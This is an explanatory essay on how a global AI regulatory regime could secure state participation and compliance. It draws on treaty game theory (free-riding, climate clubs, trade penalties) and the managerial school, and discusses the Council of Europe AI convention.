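# Benefits and enforcement in a global system of AI regulation

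## What a global AI regime would do and why states hold back

A global AI regime would be a set of agreed international rules for artificial intelligence, and the bodies and procedures that apply them. States have built regimes for trade, the ozone layer, banking and tax. For AI, they have so far produced a number of declarations, one treaty that is not yet in force, and many plans. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the legal research institute LawAI, covers 49 proposals for new institutions alone.

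One view is that states join a regime and keep its rules when they benefit from membership and would lose more than they gain by breaking the rules. If so, the designers of an AI regime should spend most of their effort on rewards and penalties. But much of that effort should go elsewhere if the view is wrong, or holds only for some states and some kinds of rule.

### What the regime would consist of

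A global AI regime needs shared standards for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). These might require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or to protect its parameters from theft. The regime also needs monitoring, so that members can learn whether the others are complying. Auditors might inspect developers, or an agency might track compute (the chips used to train and run AI, and the calculations done on them). It needs incentives to comply, something a member gains by keeping the rules or loses by breaking them. And it needs a governing body to write the standards, revise them as the technology changes, and decide how to respond to breaches.

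*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar body, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It leaves open why states would join, and lists "incentivizing participation" among the key challenges.

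Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the work differently, into scientific understanding, common standards, the sharing of AI's benefits, and collective security. It treats benefit sharing, which means giving other states access to AI, its inputs or its proceeds, as a goal in its own right, chiefly for the sake of poorer countries. An enforcer would instead use the same access as a reward for following the rules, which works only if the provider can withdraw it. Ho and colleagues also mentioned this second use, but called it more speculative.

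The Carnegie Endowment also doubts that there will be a single governing body. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and none in charge of the others. States can build this without first agreeing on a single treaty. But a state that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another body or found a rival, which makes penalties much less effective.

### Which harms cross borders

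Many AI harms need no international rules. If an employer's hiring software discriminates against women, that country's laws can forbid it and its courts can award damages. Harms are harder to address when the victims live under a different government from the people who built the model. Ho and colleagues gave several examples: models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons, models that write malicious code or find weak points in infrastructure, disinformation, and accidents with systems used in high-stakes work. Some of this was a forecast in 2023. By May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) could report that frontier models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that misuse of a model could cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

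A government has power over the developers on its territory and the products on its market, but little over an attacker abroad who uses a foreign model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make this problem worse because no company controls access to them after release. Strict national rules also give developers a reason to move their work to laxer countries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats this practice, called regulatory arbitrage, as the main weakness of national AI regulation.

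National law can still have some effect abroad. LawAI describes a strategy of regulating at home and letting the effects spill over. Export controls on AI chips affect countries that never agreed to them, and foreign firms may adopt EU rules to sell to EU customers, which is called the Brussels effect. Both depend on foreigners wanting chips or customers, so neither puts pressure on a government laboratory that has its own chip supply and nothing to sell.

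### Free-riding

Suppose that ten states each host a frontier developer. Safety testing slows a developer down, and the lost time costs its state 3 units of whatever that state cares about. Each developer's testing also lowers the expected damage from accidents and misuse by 10 units, but this gain spreads evenly over all ten states, so the state that bears the cost gets back only 1. The numbers are arbitrary. One state's position then looks like this:

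| | The other nine test | The other nine skip testing |
|---|---|---|
| This state tests | 10 − 3 = 7 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| This state skips testing | 9 | 0 |

The state gains 2 units by skipping the tests, whatever the others do. But if all ten states reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of the 7 it would have had if all ten had tested. A state that skips while the rest test is free-riding, because it benefits from the others' restraint without sharing the burden. Its developer moves faster, while the other nine states bear nine tenths of the extra risk.

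More generally, take *n* states, a cost *c* of testing, and a total benefit *b* from one state's testing. A state will test voluntarily only if *b/n* is greater than *c*, while the group as a whole gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*. Free-riding is a problem when *c* lies between *b/n* and *b*. A penalty for skipping, or a reward for testing, solves it if it is worth more than *c − b/n*, which is 2 in the example. An agreement with such a term could be self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains by joining and keeping it, with no authority above the parties. For this to work, the other members must be willing to impose the penalty, even though doing so may also hurt them. The term must also put states that never join at a disadvantage, or a state could escape the consequences of skipping by staying out.

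*The Tragedy of Productivity* objects to AI treaties on the ground that no global authority can enforce them. The same is true of every treaty between sovereign states, so we can't tell from this alone whether an AI treaty would fail.

The real numbers for AI are in dispute and could be better or worse than these. A state that hosts a reckless developer may suffer much more than an even share of the damage, and if it expects to, it has reason to require testing even without a treaty. Ho and colleagues likewise thought that the safety of advanced systems could still be a shared interest of the major powers, although monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very hard. But the loss from restraint, set at 3 here, grows with the value a state puts on being ahead. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted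 to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment had noted in 2024 that Chinese policymakers were already relaxing some AI rules because they feared holding back their own industry. Both examples show governments under pressure not to restrain themselves unilaterally, but they leave open what either would do under an agreement that also bound its rival.

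### Public goods and club goods

The lower risk in the example is a public good, a benefit that no one can withhold from anyone else. If nine states make a catastrophe less likely, the tenth is safer too, whatever it has done. A regime that produces only safety therefore has no benefit it can take away from a free-rider.

A club good is a benefit that members enjoy and can deny to outsiders. Access to a frontier model through its developer's servers is one, since the developer can refuse an account. Advanced chips are another, as long as few countries make them, and so is permission to sell in a large market. A regime that reserves goods like these for its members can make states worse off for staying out.

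Publication can turn a club good into something close to a public good. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer withhold the model from anyone. The same is true of results from safety research, which are usually meant to be shared.

### Participation, compliance and depth

Participation is whether a state joins a regime and stays in it. Compliance is whether a member does what the rules require. Depth is how much the rules change states' behavior from what it would have been without them.

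A treaty could require each member to publish a national AI strategy. If nearly every state joined and published one, participation and compliance would both be close to perfect. But if most of these governments had already planned to publish a strategy, the treaty would change almost nothing. Another treaty could ban training any model above a certain size. It would demand much more of its members, and they might all comply fully, but participation would be inadequate if the two states with the largest developers stayed out.

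*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes strict limits on frontier AI, identifies the two most likely ways for a deep agreement to fail. Countries outside it might build the forbidden systems (a failure of participation), or member states might run covert projects (a failure of compliance).

A count of members can also mislead because a state with no frontier developer has no testing to skip. It gains from the others' restraint and gives up little by joining, so a hundred such members may do less for safety than one state that hosts a leading laboratory. Not every state has made even the commitments that require little. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety.

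Depth tends to reduce participation and compliance, because the more a rule demands, the larger *c* becomes and the more a state can save by staying out or cheating.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Parties must keep measures in place so that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including measures on transparency, risk assessment and remedies for victims. According to *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), a brief from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, the negotiators kept to general principles partly because detailed rules would soon be out of date and partly because they might deter signatories.

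The Council of Europe's convention on AI leaves out much of what a frontier AI regime would be for. It does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use. For private companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its choice at any time.

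The Council of Europe's AI convention attracted signatures fairly easily. The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a treaty register, showed 21 signatories in late October 2026. According to a Council of Europe leaflet, they include every G7 member (France, Germany and Italy through the EU's signature). But only the EU has ratified the convention, and so agreed to be bound by it, which it did on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. If all four did so in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force in April 2027.

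Ratifying the convention also seems to have required little of the EU that it was not already doing, at least in regulating private companies. In the declaration that the Dutch government reproduces, the EU undertakes to apply the convention to those companies through its AI Act, a law it had passed two years earlier.

The AI convention has no penalties. Each party appoints its own overseers and reports on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, and they are to resolve disagreements by negotiation or other peaceful means. The conference may restrict a state's part in its work if that state has lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious violation of the organisation's statute, but breaking the AI convention does not trigger this. Computer Weekly's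 *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, who expected the lack of strict enforcement criteria to limit the treaty's effect.

The conference could still add a proper review of each state's conduct once the treaty is in force. GPPi recommends one but concedes that strict reporting standards might deter states that have not yet joined, even if they improve compliance.

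### The position in December 2026

The enforceable AI rules are national or European. The EU's AI Act provides for fines, China binds its companies by regulation, and some American states have their own laws. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary company commitments, most recently the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The Council of Europe's international convention on AI has only one ratification. China and 28 other countries founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that the two countries had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. No global body can penalise a state for what it, or a company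 on its soil, does with AI.

### Where the positions part

People disagree about whether penalties would close this gap. In the ten-state example, a penalty worth more than 2 units was enough, but the example assumes that states weigh what they would gain and lose and act on the result. A treaty with penalties may mostly attract governments that already meant to comply. Some governments may also break rules because they lack the staff or money to apply them, and a fine would not provide either.

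Rewards can draw states into a regime only if AI's benefits can be withheld from those that stay out. A regime that offers its members models or chips has leverage only over states that can't download something nearly as good, get it from a rival supplier or build it themselves.

A global regime also has to detect violations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found no structured way to judge whether currently proposed agreements are enforceable. They start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They warn that this may get harder over time, because more actors will be able to cheat if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute.

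The last dispute is over power. The United States and China lead in AI, so a regime that could not penalise either of them would leave the conduct that matters most unpunished. But they are also the states best able to withstand a penalty or retaliate.

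## The case for rewards and penalties

States keep most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties specify a punishment for breaking them. By the early 1990s, some political scientists and lawyers had concluded that penalties were mostly unnecessary, because governments generally mean to comply and breaches come from vague wording, weak administrations and events outside a government's control. If they were right, an AI regime might not need penalties either. The case for rewards and penalties rests on a different explanation of the same record.

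### Why states keep easy promises

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance with treaties is high but disputes what follows from it. Governments choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. High compliance could therefore mean either that states will keep any promise without a threat of punishment or that they avoid promises that would need one.

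In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either place, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, and a count of mistakes means little unless she knows how hard the pieces were.

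How hard a treaty is to comply with depends on its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. Downs and colleagues estimated depth by comparing a treaty's terms with what states were doing when they signed, or with where they were already heading. Many arms control agreements look shallow by this measure. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about their existing numbers, but let both sides add submarine-launched missiles and improve their existing weapons. Its successor, SALT II, left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Good compliance with such terms is little evidence of how states would behave under more demanding ones. The same would be true of EU compliance with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

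### Why deeper rules need stronger penalties

Downs and colleagues used a model of two trading states to show how a treaty's depth and punishment are connected. Without a treaty, each state sets a tariff of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but either would temporarily gain more by raising its tariff again while the other's stayed low. As the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of keeping the treaty. The victim can punish a cheat only by returning to high tariffs itself.

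In one model of a tariff treaty between two states, a 5 percent cut holds if cheating is punished for two periods. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, but each extra period adds less, and even a permanent return to high tariffs supports a cut of only about 37 percent. Both states would be better off with a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. To deter cheating, a punishment must make the offender lose at least as much as it would gain from the offence, even if that loss doesn't match the harm done to the victim.

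If this is right, demanding treaties should either come with strong penalties or suffer deliberate breaches. Some fit this pattern. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, had more compliance problems than any other arms control agreement. The United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Vague wording explains some of these problems, but it hardly explains the oversized ships.

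Oil pollution at sea is a more encouraging case. From 1954 to 1978, states tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged, but tankers kept discharging several times the legal amount. A new convention, MARPOL, instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, and almost every owner fitted the tanks. But inspectors can see a ballast tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the change improved both detection and penalties, and this case can't show which did more.

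Three treaties from the end of the Cold War are hard to reconcile with the argument that ambitious agreements need enforcement. They removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut conventional forces and strategic weapons without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded that such agreements exist, but discounted these three because the Soviet political system that would have kept the weapons had since disappeared. This is only partly convincing, since the superpowers signed the missile treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

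They also conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They chose their cases as counterexamples, so the cases can't show how often penalties are necessary. They established only the narrower point that good compliance with shallow rules is not evidence that states would keep deep rules without penalties.

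One explanation for why so few treaties have strong penalties is that political leaders expect a domestic industry to sometimes press them to break the rules. They therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating, but low enough that cheating is still worthwhile when the pressure is strong. A government that hosts a leading AI developer would have the same motive to keep penalties weak.

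### Barrett's simple game

A state can answer a broken trade deal by raising tariffs on the offender alone, but it can't single out the offender this way when a treaty supplies a public good. If the other members respond to a free-rider by dropping their own safety tests, they lose as well. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined two economic models of treaties that no third party can enforce, and found in both that the treaties could do little when many countries shared the resource.

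Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, set out a simple version of the problem. There are *N* identical states, and each either restrains itself or does not. If *q* other states restrain themselves, a state gets

- *b*(*q* + 1) if it also restrains itself
- *a* + *bq* if it does not

Here *b* is what one state's restraint is worth to each state, including the one that restrains itself. (In the earlier ten-state example, *b* was the total benefit to all ten.) A state that does not restrain itself keeps *a*, the value of carrying on as before. By assumption, *bN* > *a* > *b* > 0.

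The second payoff exceeds the first by *a* − *b*, whatever *q* is, so free-riding always pays.

With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, this is the earlier ten-state example with 3 added to every payoff. Each state gets 10 if all restrain themselves and 3 if none does. If only one state defects, it gets 3 + 9 = 12, and the nine that restrain themselves get 9 each.

### Small or shallow

States can do a little better than this without outside penalties. Suppose the members of an agreement decide together whether to restrain themselves, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 2, the values Barrett and Dannenberg used. Two members would get only 4 each from restraint, so they would choose not to restrain themselves and keep 5 each. Three members would get 6 each from restraint. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the leaver's payoff would drop to 5, so nobody leaves.

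If a fourth member left, the other three would keep the agreement going, and the leaver would get 5 + 6 = 11 instead of 8. The agreement therefore stops at three members, whether the world has ten states or a hundred. In a world of ten, the three members get 6 each and the seven outsiders get 11 each, although full cooperation would have given every state 20.

The threat that the others will give up restraint if one leaves holds the three together. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes this as an implicit carrot and stick, and notes that a coalition that carries out the threat also punishes itself. The threat works only if a single departure makes restraint pointless for the rest.

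Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found a similar pattern when members can also choose how much effort to make. When ten identical countries act alone, each makes a tenth of the effort that would be best for the group. If they can form agreements, they settle into five pairs, and each country's effort rises to a fifth of that level. Larger groups would agree on a higher common effort, further from what each member would do alone, so each would gain more by leaving.

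Negotiators can get wider membership by asking for less. Barrett pointed out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that free-riding may continue even when every affected country joins a treaty, because each does too little. A treaty can be "narrow but deep" or "broad but shallow". He favoured the broad kind for problems like climate change, where wider participation makes the same total reduction cheaper. The choice may be different for AI, because a few states host nearly all frontier development. A small agreement could cover most of it if those states were members.

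Barrett argues that writing a very large penalty into the treaty does not resolve the dilemma, because punishing a state usually hurts the states that do the punishing, and a larger punishment hurts them more. Game theorists have shown that patient players who expect to meet again can sustain almost any level of cooperation by threatening to withdraw their own. But this result assumes that the players never renegotiate, and governments do. After a breach, the injured states may all prefer a new deal to years of mutual punishment, and a potential offender can foresee this. With three or more players, there may be no credible threat that sustains full cooperation.

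The problem is often worst when the gains from cooperation are largest, because those are the cases that need the stiffest penalties.

### Penalties from outside the agreement

A way around this is to punish free-riders with penalties unrelated to the public good. Nordhaus called these "external" penalties. If a country won't help to protect whales, for example, other countries can tax its exports. This reduces trade that the country values without harming the whales.

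Suppose each member of the ten-state agreement can impose a loss of 0.4 on each outsider, perhaps by a tariff or by refusing to sell it chips. With *q* members already in, an outsider gets 3 + *q* − 0.4*q*. If it joined, it would get *q* + 1. Joining is better when 0.4*q* is greater than 2, or *q* is greater than 5, so a state gains by joining only once six others are in.

The threshold rises if imposing the penalty also costs members money. Suppose each member loses 0.3 per outsider, through lost sales or higher prices. A new member would then lose 0.3 for each of the remaining 9 − *q* outsiders it helps punish.

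| Other states already in | Stay out | Join, if penalties cost members nothing | Join, if each penalty costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A state now needs to see seven others inside before it gains by joining. In general, if *p* is the loss that each member imposes on each outsider and *e* is what this costs the member, joining pays when

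*q* > [(*a* − *b*) + *e*(*N* − 1)] / (*p* + *e*)

Both "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are stable in this example. If all ten states are inside, a state that leaves sees its payoff fall from 10 to 8.4. If all ten are outside, a state that joins alone gives up at least 2 units and can do little damage to the other nine. Without the penalty, free-riding is always the better choice. With it, each state wants to do what most of the others do, but they may still end up in the worse of the two outcomes.

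A treaty can help by taking effect only after enough states have signed. With the 0.3 cost, that number is eight, because each signatory then has seven others beside it. A state risks nothing by signing, because it has no obligations until eight have signed. Once they have, the last two states also gain by joining. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, groups that used a rule of this kind coordinated more reliably than groups in which one player could trigger the link. The calculation treats all states as alike, but a frontier AI treaty would also have to name the states whose participation is essential.

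The example also shows why deeper agreements are harder to enforce with outside penalties. Suppose stricter rules double both the benefit of restraint and the value of refusing it, so that *b* = 2 and *a* = 6. Full cooperation would now give each state 20 instead of 10. But a lone defector would gain 4 units and lose only 3.6, so the same penalty would no longer deter defection.

### What rewards can do

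A reward can work without a threshold number of members, because a separate benefit worth more than 2 units makes joining worthwhile even for the first state. Ten rewards of 2 units total 20 units, well below the 70 that the group gains from full cooperation, but each state would prefer the others to provide them. Barrett argued that payments alone therefore do very little to expand what a self-enforcing agreement can achieve. If rich countries pay poor ones to take part, someone has to make sure the rich countries keep paying.

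Rewards and penalties can be more useful in sequence. In the ten-state example where members lose nothing by imposing penalties, the first state to join needs a reward of just over 2 units, the second just over 1.6 and the third just over 1.2. After six have joined, the rest need no reward because the penalty is enough. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* reached a similar conclusion from a model in which cooperation spreads through a population. Reward worked best while cooperation was low, and the best policy switched to punishment once cooperation reached a certain level. The paper adds that this policy is unlikely to be realistic for climate agreements because states find punishment so hard to carry out.

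Other designs rely on rewards at every stage. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes refunds meant to persuade countries to make deep commitments, keep them and remain members. A continuing reward also works as a penalty for leaving if a state would lose it by withdrawing.

Barrett gave another reason to combine rewards and penalties. Some states damage a shared resource but have little interest in protecting it. Sanctions might force them to join an agreement, but they would be paying for something that mainly benefits others, so he thought the threat was acceptable only if they were also compensated. The same could apply to a poor country that bears the cost of new AI rules but has no frontier AI industry and little access to frontier AI products.

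### Secret breaches

Penalties on outsiders are easy to target because everyone knows which states have not joined. Barrett argued that a regime able to deter states from staying out will also deter its members from cheating. The worst a member can do is act as if it had never joined, so a penalty that makes staying out unattractive should make cheating unattractive too.

This argument assumes that the other members detect violations. In the ten-state example, a member that secretly drops its restraint gets 12 instead of 10. If the other nine find out, each imposes a loss of 0.4, for a total of 3.6. If the probability of being caught is *d*, the cheat gains 2 and expects to lose 3.6*d*. A member therefore benefits from cheating if *d* is below 2/3.6, or about 56 percent. Catching half of all violations would not deter any of them, even though the penalty is almost twice the gain.

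A heavier penalty lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If each member imposed a loss of 0.8, a 28 percent chance would be enough, as long as members were willing to accept the greater burden of punishing. Wrongful penalties raise the required chance because they make honesty less valuable. If honest members face a 10 percent chance of being wrongly penalised, the regime must catch about 66 percent of cheats. If a secret AI programme were worth 4 units rather than 2, the original penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain.

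### Nordhaus's climate club

The numbers in the ten-state example are invented, but Nordhaus tried to estimate real ones for climate change. Members of his proposed club would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus thought tariffs based on the carbon content of each product were too weak to bring countries in, although they might seem fairer. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a duty on the carbon in that electricity would hardly affect its coal plants. The EU's carbon border levy is a tariff of this kind, and EU institutions hope it will push other countries towards stricter policies, according to *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*.

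A small uniform tariff also has an advantage over most sanctions, because the countries that impose it can profit from it. When a large buyer taxes imports, it pushes down the price foreign sellers receive and keeps the revenue. Members would then be willing to punish outsiders out of self-interest, provided the outsiders did not retaliate.

Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India, and uses economic data for 2011. Each region compares its income inside and outside the club, counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage avoided and the effect of tariffs. A computer search then looks for a club that no region or set of regions would gain by joining or leaving. He tried all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent. In each, he set the carbon price equal to the assumed worldwide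 damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

| Carbon price per ton | Participation found |
|---|---|
| $12.50 | None without a tariff; all regions from a tariff of about 2% |
| $25 | None without a tariff; nine of 15 regions at 1%; all from about 2% |
| $50 | None without a tariff; about three regions, in shifting groups, at 2%; 13 regions at 6% |
| $100 | None without a tariff; about four regions, in shifting groups, at 9%; not all regions even at 10% |

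No region joined without a tariff, but modest tariffs were enough when the target carbon price was modest. With a $50 target, a 5 percent tariff secured over 90 percent of the possible gains. With a $100 target, most regions preferred to pay the tariff and stay out. So few joined that medium tariffs produced a lower average carbon price with the $100 target than with the $50 target.

Nordhaus explained the failure at a carbon price of $100 by comparing costs. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would set its own price at $2.50 when the right global price is $25, and at $10 when it is $100. Joining would mean raising its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second, while the tariff on outsiders would hurt it no more at the higher price.

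Regions also differed in how readily they joined. Across all combinations that included a tariff, Canada took part in 88 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and India in 53 percent. Countries with carbon-intensive economies had the most to lose by joining. If AI regulation follows the same pattern, the states with the largest frontier industries may be the hardest to attract.

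Nordhaus presented the model as an extended example, not a draft treaty. It leaves out ideology and domestic politics and assumes each additional ton of emissions does the same damage. He noted that a catastrophic threshold would change the problem. Many different combinations of countries might then keep the world below it, and an agreement that survived one departure might not survive several. Some people expect AI risk to have such a threshold. If it does, his participation figures would be a poor guide even if the rest of his analysis applied to AI.

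### Would the targets retaliate?

The most serious objection is that outsiders might retaliate. In the model, they accept the tariff and impose none in return. Nordhaus justified this by assuming that governments would amend trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg replied that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because the expectation of retaliation is what keeps countries from imposing tariffs. In an earlier set of slides, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, Barrett called Nordhaus's assumption implausible.

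One of Nordhaus's examples shows how much may depend on whether countries outside the club retaliate. With a carbon price of $25 and all other rich countries in the club, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion with a 4 percent tariff. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion difference comes from avoiding the club's tariff. The other $36.7 billion is what the United States would earn by taxing imports from countries still outside. If those countries taxed American goods in return, much of that gain could disappear. Without any of it, joining would still be worth $7.4 billion, before subtracting the losses from retaliation.

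When Barrett and Dannenberg allowed outsiders to retaliate in their simple model, the incentive to join weakened but did not always disappear. If the gains from trade are too small compared with the gain from free-riding, linking trade to membership achieves nothing. If they are large enough, universal membership remains stable, but a state wants to join only once more than half of the others have joined. If every outsider in the ten-state example retaliates by imposing the same loss of 0.4 on each member, a state benefits from joining only once eight others are in, compared with six when nobody retaliates.

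Retaliation does the least harm to an agreement that every state has already joined. A single state that leaves can inflict a loss of 0.4 on each of the nine remaining members, but it loses 3.6 itself. Retaliation does the most harm at the beginning, when a few members face many outsiders. This strengthens the case for a treaty that takes effect only after enough states have signed.

But the advantage nine members have over one outsider depends on the states being the same size. A large economy outside the club could hurt several members badly, and they might drop the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg left to further research the question of whether the gains from trade are large enough for such a link to work for climate change. Nobody can yet reliably quantify the same comparison for AI.

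### AI proposals that use this reasoning

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether states enforce common standards. Members would restrict AI-related trade with uncertified states. Under this approach, called conditional market access, a country admits products or services only from places that meet the regime's standards. Ho and colleagues suggested, more speculatively, rewarding states that follow the rules with access to AI. The draft superintelligence treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) would let members act against states that try to build the systems it forbids.

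These proposals require very different amounts of restraint. Certification that required some testing before release might resemble the $25 carbon price, at which small penalties led every region to join. A ban on the most capable systems is closer to the $100 price. States that expect a decisive advantage from those systems would give up far more by joining, and might accept a heavy trade penalty to stay out.

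## The case for help, openness and shared norms

A penalty can deter only a government that can comply and knows what the rule requires. If a state breaks a rule because its officials misread the rule or because it has no one who can apply it, a larger penalty changes little. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that most breaches have causes like these. Political scientists call their approach the managerial school, because it treats breaches as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, George Downs, one of the critics behind the school orchestra analogy, summarised the managerial view as holding that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

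### Why states might comply without threats

Chayes and Chayes doubted that anyone could measure how often states comply with treaties. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate. They therefore treated "states generally keep their treaties" and "states keep them only when it is in their interest" as competing assumptions, not findings. The second assumption leads to sanctions, which states seldom use because they are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective. Chayes and Chayes thought the first was more useful to people trying to improve compliance.

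They gave three reasons why it is plausible that governments usually comply with treaties. Governments don't have time to recalculate the value of every treaty, so officials usually follow the existing rule, and anyone who proposes an open breach has to persuade the others. States also help to write the treaties they join, so the terms reflect some of their interests. And governments feel bound by law and expect others to feel the same. For example, if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have made a limited military or political response. Building one in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have endangered cooperation on everything else.

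The last example partly supports the other side, since a government acting out of self-interest would also want to avoid a broad loss of cooperation. Other evidence is just as hard to assign to either side. Chayes and Chayes cited a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. This may be because the United States took its promises seriously or because it made few inconvenient ones.

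### Unclear rules, weak administrations and delay

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required countries to place early-warning radars along the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge. More detailed rules reduce disputes over meaning but create loopholes. An AI treaty that required testing "before release" would be similarly unclear if a developer used an untested model internally for a year.

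Many treaties also require governments to control private conduct. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent has to pass laws, write regulations, and inspect power stations and cars. Rich states can fail at this too. Iraq obtained supplies for its nuclear weapons programme from firms in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports. Under an AI regime, governments would have to supervise developers whose systems few civil servants understand.

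The third cause is delay. Large economic changes take years, so a state that is out of compliance at a given moment may still be on its way to complying.

### How threats can keep states out

When states negotiate, they consider the risks of failing to comply themselves. Chayes and Chayes noted that essential parties may refuse strict rules if they doubt that members will comply, which may lead to a looser agreement. Penalties give an honest but badly prepared government another reason to object.

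Suppose that joining a regime and complying leaves a state 1 unit better off than staying out, and that cheating would save it another 2. The regime detects and penalises every breach, deliberate or not. If honest members have a 25 percent chance of breaching by accident, the penalty must be above about 2.7 units to deter cheating, because honest members also incur it a quarter of the time. It must also be below 4, or honest states won't join. If the chance of an accidental breach is 40 percent, the penalty would have to be both above 3.3 and below 2.5, which is impossible. Negotiators would then have to weaken the rule or help members comply. If help reduced the chance of an accidental breach to 10 percent, any penalty between about 2.2 and 10 would work.

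The numbers are invented. A penalty on outsiders would widen the range by making it worse to stay out. A regime could also excuse accidents, but it would need a way to distinguish them from deliberate breaches.

### From reports to stricter rules

A managerial regime starts with reports. Under a treaty on testing, each member might report every year which frontier models its developers had released, who had tested them and what the tests had found. Other members would then review the report and ask about anything missing or suspicious, and the reporting state would have to explain it.

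The response depends on the state's explanation. If the rule is unclear, a body created by the treaty can interpret it. The International Monetary Fund's governing board used such a power to decide that the fund could attach economic conditions to its lending. If the state lacks staff or expertise, other members can provide training, money or evaluators. If neither excuse holds, the state has to choose between complying and openly defying the rule. Chayes and Chayes thought this choice was uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

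Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. The parties asked a group of experts to find out why. Most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, and most of those could not do so without technical help, so fining them would not have produced the missing data.

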